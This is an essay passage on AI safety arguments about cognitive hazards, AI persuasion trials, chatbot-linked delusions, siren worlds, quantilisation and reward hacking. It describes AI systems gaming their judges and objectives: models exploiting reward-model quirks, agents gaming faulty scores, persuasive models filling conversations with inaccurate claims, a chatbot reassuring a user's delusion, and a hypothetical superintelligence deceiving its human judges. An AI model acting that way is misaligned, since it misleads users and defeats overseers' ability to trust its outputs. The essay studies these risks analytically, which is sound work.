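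Later researchers have done without the model. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, published in March 2026, describes experiments in which a computer designs each new batch of pictures based on how strongly a monkey's neuron fired in response to the previous batch, so a living brain serves as the verifier. In people, *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* used models of brain scans to design pictures that alter activity in chosen regions. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* applied a similar method to a model of the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

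These results are the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that a good enough model of a brain makes it possible to search for inputs that do surprising things to it. But the experimenters controlled only the firing of a few sites for a fraction of a second, and they didn't make a monkey do anything. A picture that strongly excites neurons tuned to faces may make the animal see something like a face, but what it does next depends on its memories, its appetites and whatever else is going on. The experimenters also needed recordings from electrodes inside each animal's head to fit the model, and these provide far more information about a brain than a social media profile could.

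Gaziv and colleagues also used their model to test whether one fixed alteration could have the same effect on any photograph. The model predicted an average effect of roughly zero, so every photograph needed its own alteration. Artificial networks are more vulnerable. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google designed a sticker that made several image classifiers label a picture of a banana as a toaster when the sticker was next to the banana. Choosing a label is all a classifier does, so the sticker comes close to universal control over it.

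The contrast is only weak evidence against a stencil that would work wherever somebody sprayed it. The prediction came from a model, and nobody tested it on animals. The task was also harder than Brown's, because the alteration had to excite certain neurons without affecting their neighbours. A picture that fills the viewer's field of view also doesn't have to work against every background.

### Persuasion trials

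The evidence about words comes from large experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The typical combination of model and method moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start.

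A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message from the same model, but knowing something about the listener hardly helped. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point. Such details are far less than a model of somebody's brain, but social media profiles contain similar information, so this result favours Soberskeptic.

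Packing the conversation with factual claims made it more persuasive, though the claims didn't have to be true. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions, compared with a non-political chat.

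| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

None of the 275 people in those two studies did better than the average for AI. In another study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

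There is now evidence, which Soberskeptic said did not exist, that a mind could be better at this than the best humans, at least in typed conversations between strangers. The listeners also failed the first of Oldhand's security conditions rather badly, since how much they thought a partner had made up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had got wrong.

Yet the AI systems' advantage came from delivering more claims, and they don't seem to have won by finding especially powerful words. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

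The effects also fell far short of control. Only 48 per cent of the people who began by opposing a statement supported it after talking to an AI. The participants were paid volunteers who had nothing to lose by changing their minds. When the researchers contacted 2,782 of them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

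### Whether persuasion has levelled off

Early evidence pointed against a steep rise in AI's power to persuade, which might have put control of a person only a few generations of models away. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 written messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject. Once a model does that nearly all the time, it has little to gain from further improvement.

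The effect of conversations has not levelled off in the same way. In the 2025 trials, each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model added about 1.6 points. At that rate, getting from 15.9 points to 30 would take almost nine tenfold increases, or nearly a billion times as much computation.

Training matters as well as size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size but had different later training differed by 3.5 points. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, concludes that above a certain size, other factors such as specialised training may matter more. A forecast based on size alone could therefore be much too low.

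The 2026 trials included newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the average effect was still below the 15.9 points estimated for the best combination in 2025. The issues and control conversations were different, so we can't conclude that persuasion has reached a plateau. The results do show that persuasion didn't increase sharply during a year of rapid progress in other fields.

If AI persuades by supplying more claims, this method should eventually stop producing gains, because people can only take in so much. A reply of nearly 300 words already takes over a minute to read, and writing faster won't help much once readers can't keep up. A big further gain would have to come from something else, such as knowing which single argument would move a particular listener. Personal information has only a small benefit, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do this.

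### Delusions linked to chatbots

Most of the trial conversations ended within 15 minutes. An attempt to take control of a person could involve much longer contact, and the closest evidence comes from people who talked to chatbots for weeks.

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported on one of them in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, talked to OpenAI's ChatGPT for about 300 hours over three weeks, writing about 90,000 words and receiving over a million. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that endangered the world's computer security. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and the chatbot's answers reassured him. He stopped believing it after he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly false.

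In the same year, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping very little and taking prescribed stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis, so her doctors couldn't say how much the chatbot had contributed.

Single cases can't settle whether chatbots cause delusions, because so many people use chatbots that some would develop delusions anyway. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or 560,000 of some 800 million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Roughly 25 people in every 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, so about 200,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would do so in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many others were already ill.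 Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many of the 560,000 a chatbot made ill, how many it made worse, and how many were unaffected.

The transcripts make it hard to deny that the chatbot played a part in Brooks's case. He was apparently well beforehand, and the chatbot supplied most of the words and all of the reassurance. Oldhand would add that nobody was trying to deceive Brooks, and that an agent that was trying could presumably have a stronger effect.

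But the case is limited as evidence, because nobody set out to give Brooks in particular that particular belief. A product with 800 million users will have a few who happen to be vulnerable to it, while an agent that needs a certain guard to open a certain door has to succeed with that guard. Even the most extreme human examples fall well short of controlling an arbitrary person by words alone. More than 900 people died in 1978 at the settlement of the American preacher Jim Jones in Guyana, most of them from poison he had told them to take. These people had chosen to follow Jones, and he had spent years gaining power over them, isolated them in a jungle and surrounded them with armed guards. Some of his followers still escaped.

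### What would settle the strongest claim

To test directly for universal control, experimenters could fix the input in advance and choose a harmless action, such as pressing the left of two buttons, then offer people good money to press the right one. If 300 people in a row saw the input and pressed left, we could be 95 per cent confident that it works on at least 99 per cent of people like them, because an input that worked on fewer would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run. The hard part would be justifying the experiment to an ethics committee, since success would mean that someone already had an input that could control people.

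No failed search could prove the opposite, but a calculation narrows down what to look for. Suppose that only 1 in 10^20 of the small greyscale pictures would control any given person, and that the pictures that work on one person have no connection with those that work on another. There are more than 10^157,000 such pictures, so the expected number that would work on all of N people is about

10^157,000 × 10^(−20N).

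The expected number of pictures that would control all N people stays above 1 until N is nearly 8,000, so even if people had nothing in common, we might expect some picture to control a whole small town. For 8 billion people, though, the expected number is far below 1. Even if 99 per cent of all pictures controlled each person, the chance that a given picture worked on everybody would be about 1 in 10^35,000,000, and there would be far too few pictures for us to expect one that did.

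A picture can therefore control everyone, or nearly everyone, only if human brains share a flaw that it exploits. They do share some flaws. Most people who look at the Müller-Lyer illusion see two equal lines as unequal, even after measuring them. But measuring corrects their belief, so the flaw affects what they see without controlling what they think or do.

Evolution gives us some reason to doubt that everyone shares a worse flaw. People with a flaw that ordinary sights could trigger would have been at a serious disadvantage. This reasoning doesn't cover pictures that never occur in nature. Similarly, the Rowhammer weakness survived in so many computers partly because their normal work doesn't repeat the rapid memory access pattern behind it often enough to flip bits.

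To prove that universal control is impossible, someone would have to find a feature of the brain that blocks every route from a perceived input to a chosen action, much as the proof about 32 rules out every sum of three cubes. Neuroscientists have found no such feature. Researchers could, however, measure how much people's weaknesses have in common. They could design harmless pictures to produce a strong response in one person's brain, show them to others, and measure how much of the effect carries over, first to what people see, then to what they feel, and finally to some trivial choice. If nearly all of the effect carried over at every stage, and better models kept increasing it, a sceptic should put the chance of universal control well above 1 in 100. If the pictures changed what everyone saw but had no consistent effect on what they chose, 1 in 100 would start to seem too high.

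## When a wider search selects harmful results

If there is a picture that takes control of its viewers, someone who searches widely enough for the picture that people rate most highly may find it by accident. Viewers under its control would give it the highest rating. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued more generally in 2014 that searching every possible future for the best one would be a dangerous way to choose, even for someone able to do it.

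### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong begins with an evil superintelligence confined so well that it can only design possible futures, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to human judges. If the judges approve a future, its plan is carried out. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

The judges apply their *inspection criteria*, Armstrong's term for everything they use to examine and score a proposed future. These include their values, the places they decide to look, their summary statistics and any tricks for uncovering secrets. The AI's best move is to offer a *siren world*, a future that passes inspection while concealing something terrible. The AI could fill this world with coloured flashes if they can hack a human brain, but Armstrong thinks it could succeed without them. He imagines a world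 that looks complicated and rather frightening at first, but gives the judges what feel like insights into their own values as they study it. Each doubt they have comes to seem like new evidence that the AI understands goodness, while the suffering goes on in some part of the world too complex for a human to follow.

The same problem can arise without the AI. Any siren world it could design is already among the possible futures, so someone who searched all of them would come across it even if nobody involved meant any harm.

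Armstrong expects a search for the highest score to select a *marketing world*, a future optimised to look good to the judge rather than to be good. Armstrong considers that good worlds may be far more common than siren worlds, since it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness and a siren world needs extra machinery to hide its horrors. But the search doesn't pick at random from the worlds that pass, so good worlds could be common and still lose. A marketing world need not conceal anything. Suppose two superintelligences compete for a judge's approval, one with a population of free and happy people and the other with lifelike puppets. Whatever signs of happiness the judge looks for, the second can make its puppets show more of them.

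The same argument applies to extra checks, because they become part of the inspection criteria. If one program screens the worlds, another tests the survivors and a person reviews those that remain, the search will favour worlds that get past all three.

### Whether siren worlds exist

The step that removes the AI is valid only if siren worlds are possible, which is condition E (existence) again. Armstrong thinks they are possible because any judge's criteria are far simpler than a whole future universe.

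Suppose that a full description of a world takes N bits, but a judge's verdict depends on only n bits that the judge observes. There are 2^N possible worlds and at most 2^n sets of observations, so on average at least 2^(N−n) worlds look the same to the judge. It doesn't follow that any of the worlds that look good are terrible. A short program can check a million-line proof without ever accepting an invalid one, and a simple judge is similarly safe if every terrible world has some sign that the judge will detect.

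Random sampling can make such marks hard to avoid. Suppose ten billion people live in a proposed world and 1 per cent of them are miserable. A judge who examines 1,000 random lives will miss all the misery only about once in 23,000 inspections. The judge must draw the sample after the optimiser has chosen the world, or the search could favour worlds in which those particular 1,000 people are fine. A search through enough miserable worlds will also find some that pass by luck, so the judge must inspect the winner again with a new sample.

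Two kinds of siren world could still get through. In the first, only one person in 1,000 is miserable, and the sample will miss all ten million of them 37 per cent of the time. In the second, the miserable people might seem happy however closely the judge looks. The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether judges can recognise something terrible when they look straight at it, and much less than Armstrong suggests on the relative size of judge and world.

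Human judges may not be good at this, since listeners in the persuasion trials were bad at judging the accuracy of what they heard. A siren world also has an easier task than a strong cognitive hazard. It has to win the approval of one group of judges, who may study it for years, while the hazard has to make almost anyone do a chosen thing on sight. Someone who gives strong cognitive hazards a 1 in 100 chance of existing can therefore think siren worlds much more likely without contradiction.

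### How wide is too wide

In the discussion under his essay, Armstrong supposed that 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world, called a trap here. An optimiser draws worlds at random and chooses the one with the highest score. Any trap outscores every acceptable world, and any acceptable world outscores the rest. The table shows how the likely choice changes as the optimiser draws more worlds.

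| Worlds drawn | Expected acceptable worlds | Expected traps | Likely choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^90 | 10^-10 | 10^-30 | neither |
| 10^101 | 10 | 10^-19 | acceptable |
| 10^110 | 10^10 | 10^-10 | acceptable |
| 10^121 | 10^21 | 10 | trap |

With 10^110 draws, the optimiser will find about ten billion acceptable worlds on average, and the chance of drawing a trap is about 1 in ten billion. With 10^121 draws, it will find many more acceptable worlds but will almost certainly choose a trap. An optimiser that searches every world will always choose a trap if there is one. Armstrong suggested stopping at 10^101 or 10^102 draws, but nobody knows how common traps and acceptable worlds really are. If traps were more common than acceptable worlds, no stopping point would work.

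The size of the search matters if the optimiser compares all the worlds it samples and takes the one with the highest score. A larger sample is more likely to contain a trap, and a trap scores higher than every acceptable world. A commenter couldn't see why size should matter, since there are 10^20 acceptable worlds for every trap and the proportion is the same in a large sample as in a small one. That reasoning is right if the optimiser takes the first world that passes, which will be a trap about once in 10^20 times regardless of how long the search is allowed to run.

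The commenter accepted this and raised a better objection. The world the judge scores highest is probably not the best one, but that doesn't make it worse than the other worlds that pass. If the scores of those worlds are unrelated to how good they really are, the winner is as good on average as a random one. If the score is our best estimate of how good a world is, the winner should be better than a random one.

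Armstrong replied that A and B compete for resources. If A measures apples and B measures bananas, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Someone else added that a good world gets harder to improve, while a judge's biases stay about as easy to exploit. Both arguments are plausible, but neither applies to every faulty judge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a judge whose scores are all too high by the same amount. That judge still ranks every option correctly, so a wider search does no harm.

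A wider search does harm when the judge's worst mistakes are near the top of its ranking. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a program that gives one of three answers to a question. The judge's score is based 60 per cent on true quality and 40 per cent on an irrelevant feature, and the rarest answer has a lot of that feature.

| Answer | How often the program gives it | True quality | Judge's score |
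|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would seem reliable to anyone who tested it on a few typical answers. Now suppose we draw N answers and keep the one with the highest score. The third answer wins whenever it appears, which has probability 1 − 0.98^N. The second wins only if every draw produces it, which has probability 0.49^N. The average true quality of the winner is therefore

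0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^N − 0.3 × 0.49^N.

| Answers drawn | Average judge's score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A little searching improves the answers, because it usually replaces the second with the first. Beyond four draws the answers get worse, and by 100 draws they are much worse than the program's unselected answers. The judge's scores keep rising throughout, so they don't show the decline.

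### Settling for good enough

*Satisficing* means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Armstrong first proposed choosing at random among acceptable worlds, then agreed with a commenter that taking the first acceptable one would be better. With his numbers, this is almost perfectly safe.

The search becomes less safe as the judge gets more demanding. If the judge raises the standard until only 1 world in 10^118 is a good world that passes, while all the traps still pass, about 1 in every 101 passing worlds is now a trap. If traps are better than good worlds at passing strict tests, asking for a better world makes a horrific one more likely, a conclusion one critic found absurd.

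Another critic was horrified by the idea of pursuing a goal less effectively because we suspect it is the wrong one, and thought it would be better to correct the goal. Armstrong agreed that the problem was maximising the wrong goal, but said that nobody has the right one available.

No computer could draw 10^100 random worlds either, so Armstrong also suggested searching only realistic ones. If humanity faces 25 important yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on each of 25 very different AIs, there are 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible futures. Armstrong thinks so few are unlikely to include a marketing world, provided none of the AIs is trying to produce futures that please the judge.

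If 1 in a billion of these futures were a trap, the chance that the list contained one would be about 3 per cent. But if acceptable futures were as rare among them as among random worlds, the list would almost certainly contain no acceptable future, so the method works only if realistic futures are far better than random ones. A commenter suggested that they are, because people try to bring about things they want, so a future that could plausibly happen already reflects human values to some extent. This argument is much weaker if the decisions hand power to machines with different values.

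### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a more precise compromise, *quantilisation*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantiliser starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. If q is 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action the person might take.

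Removing the lower-ranked actions makes the remaining ones at most 1/q times as likely as before. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and h(a) the harm it does, which is never negative. Then Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, so

Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)h(a).

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, choosing from the top 10 per cent of actions therefore does at most ten times as much expected harm as copying the person. Choosing from the top 1 per cent does at most 100 times as much. The bound covers harms the designer never thought of, because it doesn't depend on why the score leaves them out.

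The bound gets weaker as the quantiliser chooses from a smaller top fraction of actions. Suppose one human action in a million leads to disaster. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 1 per cent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster with each choice. Choosing from the top millionth might produce something no ordinary person would manage, but the bound rises to 100 per cent and no longer limits the risk. Small risks also add up over many choices. A thousand independent choices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, have nearly a 10 per cent chance of causing at least one.

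MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and that a lot depends on the base distribution. A forum commenter asked where this distribution should come from if a machine can predict people very accurately. The machine might predict that someone will almost certainly do one thing, which would leave the quantiliser with nothing to choose between.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee holds. It splits true performance into the score the designer wrote down and a part the designer left out. Its main assumption is that people demonstrating the task don't do too badly, on average, on the part left out. The reason given in *when to use quantilization* is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

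A quantiliser has the best guaranteed performance of any strategy if the effects its objective leaves out can only make things worse. The guarantee fails if those effects can also make things much better. The demonstrators' average might then look fine only because a few enormous benefits offset frequent harms, and a quantiliser might keep the harms but lose the benefits. This is a serious restriction for a powerful AI, whose actions could have huge effects, good or bad.

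Carey also tried the idea in three simulated tasks with faulty scores. In one, a car has to get out of a valley and reach a finishing line, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. An agent trained to maximise this score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the score rewards a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player can score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want.

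The quantilisers did better than the maximisers in all three tasks, but one clearly beat simple imitation only in the hopping task, by copying the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilisers did slightly worse than the imitators, so ranking the demonstrations by a faulty score did not help. The glossary entry *Quantilization* reasonably calls the method "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design.

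### Turner's objection

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers don't have to create the problem these remedies address. His example is a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him want to work hard, or make him want to do whatever she would rate as hard work. At first, a child with either desire would behave the same way. But as the child who wanted high ratings grew smarter, he would notice that his mother liked the gym teacher and gave higher ratings to plans that involved spending time near the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he would find some argument or string of symbols that made her give him a perfect rating, and he would stop doing schoolwork.

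The first child has no reason to look for such a thing. He might make mistakes about what counts as hard work, but he gains nothing by fooling himself, because that would lead to less hard work. If he can think about his own thinking, he will avoid plans that are likely to mislead him. Turner says that he usually considers no more than three plans at a time, and that most of the work is coming up with sensible ones. He concludes that we should not build agents whose main goal is a high score from a judge, or treat a search through every plan as the ideal form of reasoning.

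If he is right, greater intelligence doesn't necessarily mean a wider search. An agent that understood the danger of siren worlds could deliberately leave parts of the space unexplored.

Critics replied that Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose an engineer wants an AI to make diamonds, but the AI ends up with a slightly different concept of a diamond. It may then make huge numbers of something the engineer doesn't want. This would be a clever way to make diamonds under the AI's concept, but the engineer would see it as exploiting a loophole. Turner accepts that a superintelligence with bad values would be deadly. He denies only that we need a judge who can't be fooled by any possible plan.

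Another critic pointed out that people aren't trying to maximise anybody's score, yet they invent cults and crazy ideologies and fall for them. A superintelligence would consider far more ideas than any person, so it might come across more dangerous ones. Turner said this made him think dangerous ideas were more common than he had supposed, but that an agent that tries to avoid them is still much safer than one that looks for them. The critic also worried that agents that search every plan would outcompete agents that don't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan has to waste effort defending itself against the worst of them.

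Turner's argument weakens Armstrong's, which is about an unrestricted search, not everything an intelligent agent might do. But designers still have to give an AI the right values, and Turner's own sketch involves rewarding a trained network when it collects diamonds. The agent may never search for plans that fool a judge, but its training is still a search through possible networks for one that earns high rewards.

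### Learned judges

Companies run searches of this kind when they train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to predict which answer people prefer. The companies then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the chatbot is maximising a model of human judgement rather than the judgement itself.

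In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when selection by an imperfect score goes too far. They had to judge huge numbers of answers, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people as the true measure of quality. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate it, then used only the proxies to select answers. They did this either by best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, or by training the chatbot itself to score higher on the proxy.

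They measured the strength of the selection by how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one. For each possible answer, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then average this over the answers that the new system gives. The result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-N it is about

ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 5.9 when N is 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score under best-of-N closely followed the curve

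d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. This rises to a peak at d = α/2β, then falls, and the whole gain has disappeared by the time d is twice as large. The proxy score keeps rising.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two scores as how much the chatbot exploits its judge's quirks. The gold model was also only a stand-in for people, so the experiment shows that selecting for high scores from one model eventually lowers the scores from another. Later work has used more direct measures.

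*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained language models on medical questions, using a judge that marked answers against a list of requirements, and tested them on a separate, harder set of medical questions. For the first 240 steps of training, the judge's score and the test score rose together. The test score then peaked at 31.2 per cent and fell to about 28 per cent by step 600, while the judge's score rose to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment with science questions, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

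A legal model deteriorated much faster. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that training reduced the model's accuracy on 320 test questions by 43 percentage points. After training, it got 141 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Meanwhile, its answers grew longer, cited more sources and used more legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01.

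These are single experiments, and not every faulty judge gives this result. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues found that true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the judge's errors. The same paper describes a search for better instructions to a model that looks for defects. One change raised the score for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80 per cent, mostly by copying the expected vocabulary. The model's precision at finding defects neither improved nor worsened, so the higher score meant little.

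None of these searches was anywhere near complete. Choosing the best of 10^120 random worlds would give a KL divergence of about 275, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. We can't use a curve fitted to small searches to predict what happens that far away, especially if quality can fall and then recover. The experiments also produced bad answers rather than disguised horrors. They support Armstrong's claim that the highest-scoring candidate can be worse than one from a more modest search, but they are very weak evidence that siren worlds exist. In the legal model, a sufficiently bad judge can do damage almost immediately, which suggests that Armstrong put too much emphasis on the width of the search.

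### Limiting the damage

One remedy is to update the judge as the chatbot learns to exploit it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows the damage, but that each round helps less than the last.

Companies also commonly penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains why even a moderate divergence can permit strange behaviour that scores highly but has little real value. Suppose the original chatbot gives a certain answer one time in a million. A new version that always gives this answer has a divergence of only ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8. A quantiliser that chose from the top 1 per cent could give it at most one time in 10,000.

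*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses a different penalty that limits every answer in roughly this way. If R is the highest possible score and β is the strength of the penalty, no answer can become more than about R/β times as likely as before under this penalty. With the usual penalty, the factor can be as large as e^(R/β). When R/β is 10, these limits are about 10 and 22,000.

Designers can also test whether the judge is still reliable at the top of its ranking. *Whether or Where?* (2026) compares the known true values of a fixed set of candidates with their ranks in the judge's scores. If the highest-ranked candidates are no better than those a little further down, designers should stop widening the search. This test works for legal questions because people can look up the right answers. Armstrong's judges have no such answers for possible futures, so they would have to learn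 how reliable their inspections were from smaller choices whose results they could tolerate.
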